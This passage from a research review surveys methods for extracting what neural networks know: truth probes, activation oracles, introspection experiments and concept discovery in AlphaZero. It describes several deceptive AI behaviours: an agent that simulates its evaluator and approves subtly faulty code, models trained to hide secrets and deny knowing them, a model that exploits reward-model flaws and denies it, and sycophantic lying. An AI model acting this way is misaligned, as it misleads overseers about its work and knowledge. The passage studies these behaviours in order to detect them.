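where o is what the agent observes and Pr_A is the probability in its own model. (Whether a network has beliefs that such a model could describe is a separate question.) For example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he repeats their call on the one occasion when they are wrong, he is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for agents that are capable enough and observe enough to settle the question. Rewarding true answers is then a reasonable way to train honesty, provided that the developers can recognise true answers.

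Their code-checking example shows what happens when the developers can't. An agent labels programs as correct or faulty, and an engineer rewards it whenever its label agrees with hers. With invented numbers for 100 programs, an honest agent that knows the right labels compares with a simulator of the engineer as follows:

| Programs | Engineer's label | Honest agent | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
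| 60 that work | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 30 with an obvious fault | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| 10 with a subtle fault | Correct | Faulty | Correct |
| **Reward if training includes all 100** | | 90 | 100 |
| **Reward if training leaves out the subtle faults** | | 90 | 90 |

If training includes all 100 programs, the engineer's mistakes are learnable, because the agent can tell from the code which faults she will miss. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible reward in every situation under consideration. They prove that when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels one program in ten at random, the true label still has a 90% chance of matching hers on any program, so an honest agent does as well as possible.

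If training leaves out the subtle faults, the engineer's feedback is perfect and both agents earn the full 90. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers this case. It assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data, and that the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that are equally capable on that data. Such a strategy may produce the simulator, which will later approve programs with subtle faults.

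The theorems use a strict definition of honesty, under which an agent is honest only if all its answers are. The simulator therefore counts as dishonest even though it gives the true label for 90 of the 100 programs. The theorems also don't estimate how likely a simulator is. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it may produce either agent, so the conclusion that it may produce the simulator follows almost immediately. The more substantial part of the result is that perfect feedback in training isn't enough to rule out the simulator.

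### Is real training indifferent?

Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, tends to find simple solutions early, so it may favour one agent over another that earns the same reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker models' errors. The strong models were neither perfect simulators of their teachers nor fully honest.

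Harris and colleagues tried to influence which behaviour a model learns by telling it how reliable its evaluator is. A model with 7 billion weights had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the prompt said the evaluator was. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, for an evaluator who isn't suggestible at all.

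The model wrongly accepted users' answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Of the nine training runs, which differed only in their random seed, six learned to follow the label and three kept agreeing with users. The same method and kind of data can therefore lead to either behaviour, much as the impossibility theorem allows. In this experiment anyone can see which runs failed, because the sums are easy to check.

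Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent use the same variables, so their result doesn't cover cases where the two have different concepts. They point out that it isn't clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

The theorem covers only training strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour, so it also does not exclude methods that look inside the network. An honest agent and a simulator that give identical answers may compute them differently, just as Davies's common-cause network differs internally from one that memorised its answers. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on a network's internals to future work. Such feedback requires a reliable way to read the activations, and a probe trained on the engineer's labels could have the same problem as the agent, detecting whether she would approve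 the code rather than whether it is correct.

### A probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a probe that learns without any labels, so that it has no human judgements to imitate. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers. It works in four steps:

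1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both texts. Subtract the average activations of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

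   L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

4. Answer each question with the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the probability of "Yes" is 0.85. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of 0. Swapping the two probabilities does not change the loss, so the method divides questions into two groups without identifying which group is "Yes". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy, but they also described a way to choose without labels.

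Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Across the five models that had not already trained on most of the questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this was a test of only one model.

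Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that the loss isn't specific to knowledge. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it sets p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property and the reverse for all others. Whether a human evaluator would answer yes is also such a property, so the loss can't separate a translator from a simulator.

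This proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express every such property or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, some with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about whether a film review was positive. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels then classified the reviews no better than chance. The other two methods and many of the CCS probes instead separated the prompts by the added word, some of the probes perfectly.

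In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of Alice, a character it described as an expert on film reviews. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt described only her general views and did not give her opinion of the text, almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion on the topic. In a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect was this clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view emphatically.

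These experiments added a distraction on purpose, so they don't show how often one arises by itself. But the results make it hard to attribute the earlier success to the consistency requirement. Farquhar and colleagues found that taking the direction along which the paired activations differ most gave similar predictions to CCS. They expect later methods to also struggle to distinguish what a model knows from what some character in the text would say, which is the problem of the two reporters again.

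### Models trained to err in marked contexts

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes on models they had trained to make specific errors. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Each one learned to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" did. For example, when "Bob" appears in an addition prompt, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78.

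Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the true answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. On Bob's prompts the two can differ, so testing on them shows which one the probe learned. Much as Garg does, they measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovered. The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was one trained to predict Alice's correct answers.

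The best probe used labels and pairs of opposite answers, and recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest ones. It still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. CCS recovered 54% after training on Alice's easy questions. Because CCS doesn't need labels, it can also train on all the questions, which should be an advantage, but it recovered only 15% that way.

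The result also depended on the layer. In middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly still tracked the truth on Bob's, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the model's output instead. The last layer still encoded the truth, since a probe trained there with correct labels for Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as for Alice's. A reader who already had correct labels for the untruthful context could therefore extract the truth from the last layer, but a reader who had labels only for the truthful context could do so much less reliably.

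Someone who can't obtain the right answer may still learn when to distrust the model. Mallen and colleagues compared each prompt's pattern of probe scores across all layers with the usual pattern for Alice's easy questions. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without training on any examples of untruthful answers.

These models were probably easier to read than the system in the vault would be, because their fine-tuning included correct answers to Alice's questions, including hard ones, while nobody could supply correct answers about invisible tampering. The fine-tuning method also mattered. On average, the best probe recovered 76% of the gap in models fine-tuned with small additions to the weights, and 69% in models where all the weights could change.

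### How far a truth probe carries

A probe trained on checkable statements can help with facts that nobody can check only if it also works on statements of a different kind. Even adding the word "not" can make it fail. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements are almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the same probes have an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they rank nearly every false statement above the true ones. In middle layers, they work well on both kinds.

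A probe that is always wrong would be as useful as one that is always right if people knew to reverse its answers. But to know that, they need at least a few checked answers of the new kind, and in the vault case they have none.

A probe's success depends on the model as well as the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. A comparison by Garg also points to a difference between two versions of Llama-2. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements with "smaller". Garg found that a classifier trained only on the wording of the "larger" statements gets every "smaller" statement wrong, presumably because it learns which numbers go with true statements. The published probe for the model with 13 billion weights was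 right 7% of the time, hardly better than the wording classifier. The probe for the model with 70 billion weights was right 55% of the time, so it detected something beyond the wording but was still close to guessing.

Probes also transfer poorly between subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for correct answers transfer among three sets of general-knowledge questions but often fail elsewhere. The directions of most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper calls nearly orthogonal. That threshold is loose, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Some of the probes' directions may therefore be more similar than the paper's title suggests.

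Training probes on more varied data can help a great deal. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on questions about popular misconceptions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other question sets, where 0.5 is chance. Training on several sets together raised scores by 23 to 42 points for three instruction-tuned models, but by at most about 5 points for older GPT-2 models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in a model with 70 billion weights, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. These probes failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, but a probe trained on all the types together, including these lies, did well on each.

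This last result implies that the activations contain a direction that works across all these types, but it doesn't help someone find that direction without labelled examples of the lies to be detected. A reporter that simulates its evaluator would make errors much like sycophantic ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also found that probes trained on other kinds of lies detected sycophancy considerably better in base models than in chat models. Training a language model to be an assistant may therefore make sycophantic lies harder to detect with such probes.

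### Secrets that an auditor can find

Other methods can work better than probing for finding what a model withholds. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret word, a coded instruction or the user's gender while denying that they knew it. Gekhman and colleagues had not trained their models to hide the facts that the models failed to produce. To confirm that their models had learned the secrets, Cywiński and colleagues gave them tasks that required the hidden fact. The models did far better than before the training and about as well as models given the fact in their prompt.

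A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. It succeeded more often when it received evidence from elicitation methods. The most effective methods in every setting needed access only to the inputs and outputs of the model that had the secret. Methods that used activations also helped consistently, but less. Guessing secrets of this kind therefore did not require access to a network's internals, even though the models had to encode their secrets in order to use them.

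The auditor had an easier task than the owners of the vault would have. It knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it had only two options. People also have words for these secrets, so the auditor didn't have to deal with mismatched concepts. Cywiński and colleagues could count its correct guesses because they had chosen the secrets.

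## Can a network report what it or another network encodes?

Researchers train each probe for one fixed question, so asking another means collecting new labels and training another probe. Because a language model can respond to any question a person can phrase, several research groups have trained language models to take activations and a question in ordinary English as input and answer in words.

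### Feeding activations to a language model

Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 under the name LatentQA. Each training example consists of activations, a question about them and the right answer. As Barez and colleagues explain, a commercial language model writes the questions, the answers and the prompts that produce the activations. A prompt might tell the target, the model under study, to talk like a pirate. Another model, the describer, receives the target's activations and learns to answer questions such as what tone the assistant uses.

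Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on more varied tasks. Each of their oracles is a copy of its target with a small set of additional trained weights. It works in four steps:

1. The target processes a text, and the researcher records its activation vectors for some of the tokens at one layer.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle with the layer's number, a placeholder for each vector, and a question.
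3. After the oracle's second layer, a program scales each recorded vector v to the length of the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, and adds the two:

   h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

4. The oracle's remaining layers process the result, and the oracle writes an answer.

For example, if h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), then h′ = (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). Making v ten times as long would give the same result, so the oracle receives only the direction of v.

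The training set had about a million examples from three tasks. One used Pan and colleagues' questions about the target's instructions. Another turned seven classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. That task needs no human labels because the text contains the answers.

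Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. For models that hint at a word without saying it, the oracle gave the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For models that follow a coded instruction, the oracle gave the secret 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On one of the three kinds of secret, a method that used only the target model's outputs did better than the oracle. The oracles also tend to answer even when they have little evidence, so someone looking for an unknown secret word would get about four wrong words for every right one, with no way to tell which was right.

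### Where does the answer come from?

Suppose the target processes the words "United States" and the describer, given the target's activations, identifies the currency as the dollar. The target may have encoded the currency, or the describer may have recovered the words "United States" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge, much as a strong probe can supply an answer itself.

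Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, define privileged information as what someone can learn by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They first checked whether earlier tests required privileged information. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained on LatentQA to describe activations, averaged 64% on six kinds of facts, including currencies and athletes' sports. The ordinary version also averaged 64% when it received the text and the question but no activations.

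They then trained another model to reconstruct the target's input text from its activations, and gave only this reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 78% for a describer that read activations from the same layer. On questions about athletes' sports, the Llama model scored 76% and the describer 83%. High scores on these tests therefore show that activations preserve the input, but not that the describer reports knowledge encoded in the target.

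For a stricter test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned targets on facts about invented people the describer had never encountered. When people's names matched their countries in the usual way, the describer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names were no longer a clue, the describer scored 3%. With invented countries as well as invented people, it scored 0%. The describer's answers about the shuffled facts fitted the usual associations better than what the target had learned.

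They also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the describer but not to the target. The describer still answered between 12% and 45% of the questions with the invented facts, depending on the type of fact, when a faithful describer would have had nothing to report. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each type of fact had at most ten possible values. But a describer that reports its own knowledge as the target's could seriously mislead an auditor.

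Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. They trained the oracle on activations from an ordinary model, then taught a separate copy of that model six facts about each of 100 invented people. The copy received only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name her favourite food from the copy's activations. On average across three open models, untrained describers got about 5% of such questions right and the oracles about 14%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%, although describers with narrower training did about as well on that model.

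Neither the input nor the oracle's training contained these facts, so the improvement over 5% is evidence that describers can convey something the target learned. The secret words provide similar evidence, because they did not appear in the prompts. The coded instructions are weaker evidence, because the prompt contained them in encoded form, and an oracle that recovered the prompt might have decoded them.

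The oracle still read the invented facts poorly. When Karvonen and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models directly, they answered correctly more than 80% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because the oracle reads activations at a person's name, which may not yet contain her favourite food in a readable form. Linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on a related set of facts averaged only about 25% accuracy.

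*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the original LatentQA method from its released code and trained model. The paper gives no score for LatentQA, because a low score could reflect a faulty reproduction rather than a flaw in the method.

### The advantage of shared weights

A model trained to describe another model's activations does much better if it started as a copy of that model. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral, a model from a different family, to read Llama's activations instead of using a copy of Llama, accuracy fell from 79% to 0% on currencies and from 84% to 20% on athletes' sports. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by a different Li and colleagues, which trained models to explain parts of their own computation, such as the effect of replacing certain activations. Models explained their own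 computations better than another model could.

This advantage need not involve self-knowledge. Any copy of the target would have it, because a copy uses the same activation directions for the same concepts and can interpret the target's vectors without first learning what they represent. The result shows that having the same weights helps a network interpret those vectors, but it leaves open whether the target can report its own computations without special training.

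*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) builds the describer into the target model by training a set of additional weights, called an adapter. The adapter is off while the model answers a user, so it can't affect that answer. The researchers then turn it on and insert an instruction to review the answer, and the model writes an assessment that ends in "pass" or "fail".

They tested this on a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had trained it to exploit invented flaws in a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. For instance, the model mentioned countries' populations for no good reason because it had learned that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that do this. It had also learned to deny doing so. Half of the answers under review exploited a flaw.

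| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama, reading the text | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the adapter on for the whole conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| The model with the adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The adapters in the table learned from reviews of ordinary Llama's answers, and none of their training examples contained the invented flaws. Some reviews generated with the adapters still named the flaw and said that the model had exploited it. This is good evidence that the knowledge was in the model's original weights and that the adapter made it extractable.

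This result is weaker evidence that the reviewer had access to what the model computed while writing a particular answer. A model with knowledge of the flaws could recognise an exploiting answer from its text, whoever wrote it. The most accurate reviewer didn't use the original activations, because its adapter was on for the whole conversation and changed them when the model reread its answer, and the reviewer that did use them was less accurate. Ordinary Llama also lacked both the knowledge of the flaws and the training in how to review, so comparing against it doesn't separate the effects of the two. To test for access to a particular computation, one could give the reviewer identical answers that the model had produced for different internal reasons.

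### Reports about an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) came closer to such a test by directly changing activations in several versions of Claude without changing their weights. Lindsey told Transformer, in *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, that the ability the experiments revealed had emerged without training.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would produce a different report. The influence must not pass through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent that it is in that state. For example, if a researcher stimulates activations that make a model say "love", the model may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without representing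 anything about its own thoughts.

To create a known internal state, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt, which gave a vector for "all caps". Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether the model detected anything. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. With the best layer and strength of injection, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time.

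Asking whether there is an unusual thought tests the fourth condition, because an urge to say "loud" would not by itself lead to the answer "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found a representation of the model's own state. The rest of the model's description, such as how intense the thought felt, may be made up.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so Claude's answer depended on its earlier activations. But Claude hadn't chosen the word in either case, so its second answer was wrong about where the word came from.

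Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment with large open models. They found that a model can detect that something is unusual even when it can't reliably identify the injected concept. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple, and came earlier in the reply than right ones. A model that reports an injected thought may therefore be able to detect a change, but not what the change represents.

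### Which activations can become words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that it can report. They measured how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

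Here h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token t. The matrix J_ℓ predicts how a change at layer ℓ typically alters the final layer. Multiplying it by W_U, which converts final activations into token scores, gives one direction for each vocabulary token. An activation that points along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to output "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the *Jacobian lens*. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels, because it uses the model's own mapping from activations to tokens.

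To test whether the model uses these directions, they swapped the amounts of two of them. If the first number in (3, 0.5, 7) measures "soccer" and the second measures "rugby", the swap gives (0.5, 3, 7) and leaves everything else unchanged. When told to think of a sport and then name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answered "Soccer", but after the swap it answered "Rugby".

This result is not very surprising, since the method selects directions for their effect on words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also built concept vectors without using the lens and split each into a part that the lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When they scaled both parts to the same strength, swapping the first part for that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared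 with 5% for swapping the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers prevented later layers from copying the concept into the lens directions.

The same directions also carry reasoning steps that the model doesn't write down. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, it answered "6". Such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of 50 similar questions. The model can therefore use this content in further computation as well as in reports.

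Other information affects what the model does without passing through these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". In a separate test, they gave it text with lines of a fixed width and swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties.

| Information | Task | Normal result | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the passage | Name the language | Spanish | French |
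| Language of the passage | Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Language of the passage | Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Width of a line | State the number of characters | 46 | 65 |
| Width of a line | Continue the text with line breaks | Break at about the right width | No change |

When the model only had to continue the text, the lens showed no numbers, although the model broke the lines in about the right place. It was using the width in a form that it could not directly report. When the researchers asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared in the lens. Like the cyclist's knowledge of how to turn, the width is in the system but available only for some purposes, although here a question is enough to make it available for a report.

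Variance measures how much the activations differ from case to case, not how many facts they contain, so the small share of variance doesn't mean that the model can report only 6% or 7% of what it encodes. The lens also assigns directions only to single tokens, so it shows "prompt injection" as two separate words and may miss a concept that has no short name. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified any content that the model could never put into words. To do that, they would have to rule out every possible question and every way of expressing an answer.

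### Access by the network and access by others

The experiments that exchange or inject concepts are the best evidence that a network can read what it encodes, because they change its reports or its reasoning without adding any weights. They show this mainly for simple concepts, many of which researchers inserted themselves. One result also suggests a mechanism for the reports. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of attention components that most strongly copy the lens directions between tokens, the rate at which the model reported injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components did not lower the rate.

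Activation Oracles show that a trained copy can read another network's activations, but they do not show that the original network could give the same answers. In Split Personality Training, the reader is a modified version of the model.

A network can also have information in a reportable form and still not report it. Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it normally rejects, such as lower food costs over better animal welfare. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared prominently in the lens. In 88% of these cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had been made to choose, so someone who read only its answer would have seen no sign of conflict.

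## Can people learn from a network what no person yet knows?

When an auditor guessed a model's secret word, or a describer named a currency, the experimenters already had a word for the answer. A trained network may also rely on distinctions that nobody has a word for. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with the 37th move of their second game, which it won. Anyone can look up the move, but according to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), people have yet to understand the general idea behind it.

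AlphaGo played the move, so the move isn't latent in the sense of being encoded but not expressed. The idea behind it is latent only for people, who can see what AlphaGo did but can't apply the same thinking to another position.

### Decoding a concept and acquiring one

AlphaZero, a later program from the same company, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that probes could still predict many human chess concepts from its activations. The method requires a value of the concept for each position, so it can find only concepts that people can already define. The same limit applies to finding the board inside Othello-GPT, since researchers already had both sets of labels for the discs.

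A strong network may also encode human concepts less clearly in its deeper layers, where it does its most advanced work. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence for that, because the deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

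*How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) separates three stages of work: finding a concept in a network, checking that it influences the network's behaviour, and translating it into a form people can interpret. A familiar concept needs no further translation once the probe works, but translating an unfamiliar one may be the hardest stage.

### Directions that separate good plans from worse ones

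Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack. In their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they called this "hidden knowledge". Unlike the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured, it shows in how AlphaZero plays.

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that follows possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a best line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations after every move in both kinds of line. They then looked for a vector v that scores the best line higher at each step t:

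minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t for every t

Here z⁺_t is the activation vector in the best line, z⁻_t is the one in a worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping that sum small leaves most entries at zero. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. Suppose the activations after the first and second moves are (2, 1) and (3, 0) in the best line, and (1, 1) and (1, 2) in the worse one. With v = (1, 0), the best line scores 2 and 3 and the worse line scores 1 and 1, so this vector qualifies. The vector (0, 1) fails because, after the second move, the best line scores 0 and the worse line scores 2. If the plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

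Many vectors can distinguish one better line of play from one worse line, most of them by coincidence. Schut and colleagues therefore added more of the worse lines, branching off at later moves. They also searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, modestly different in strength, chose different moves. A concept that explains why the choices differ probably emerged late in training.

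To choose which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations covered. AlphaZero's games covered only 5% more directions than the human games in layer 19 (8,269 and 7,857) and 3% more in layer 23 (6,771 and 6,544), but the positions themselves showed no such difference before the network processed them (728 and 730).

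### Filters for teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting vectors represented ideas that were already familiar or that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if they could teach its concept to a player who lacked it. They first tried teaching a version of AlphaZero from partway through its training. They picked the latest version that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained this version to match the finished network on some of those positions and tested it on others.

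This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the remaining concepts, 50 passes through a small set of examples could bring the pupil to a level that AlphaZero needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach. Pupils that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But pupils that studied a concept's examples also got better at random positions, so the examples may have been good general chess lessons as well as lessons in one concept.

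The novelty test checks whether activations from human games can account for a vector. Schut and colleagues rebuilt each vector as closely as possible from the k main directions in those activations, then from the k main directions in activations from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the error using the human directions minus the error using AlphaZero's. For example, if the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the single human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.36, so the score is 0.28. A vector passed only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors left after the earlier filter, so 17 or 18 of 1,000 original candidates would survive both.

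The score compares human games with AlphaZero's, so an idea would look new even if a grandmaster knew it but had rejected it or never reached a position that called for it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom held or had held a world championship title. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts. The players first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concept to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

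| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 as published |

(The last row is slightly inconsistent, because a rise of 6 points fits 7 of 16, while 7 of 15 would be a rise of 9.) Together, the players went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving just under half.

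In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move lets White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of three points by the usual count, and have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The players' comments on AlphaZero's ideas included "something new" and "not natural".

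Results for single concepts are weak evidence because each rests on only four puzzles before teaching and four after. A player with a constant one-in-three chance of solving any puzzle would do better on the second set 35% of the time by luck. Across all 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which seems too small. Any whole-number changes with that split and a total gain of 11 puzzles would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.8 standard errors above zero, and even that figure assumes that results for concepts taught to the same player are independent.

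The more serious problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. Some pupil networks were trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied unrelated moves by AlphaZero and then took the same test. The players may have learned only that the right answers in this study tend to look strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely for players who routinely search for unobvious moves. They call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

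Teachability is a more demanding test of extraction than a probe's accuracy. Someone who reads a property with a probe needs the network's activations for each new case, while a grandmaster who has learned a concept from AlphaZero can apply it without the network.

Chess also makes the lesson easy to check, because strong engines can evaluate any move. A scientist who finds an unfamiliar direction in a network trained on biological data has no comparable way to check it. The direction may partly reflect how a laboratory collected the data, as with the gene-activity probes that Garg examined. Confirming such a discovery would require new measurements that don't depend on the network.

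### New words for a machine's concepts

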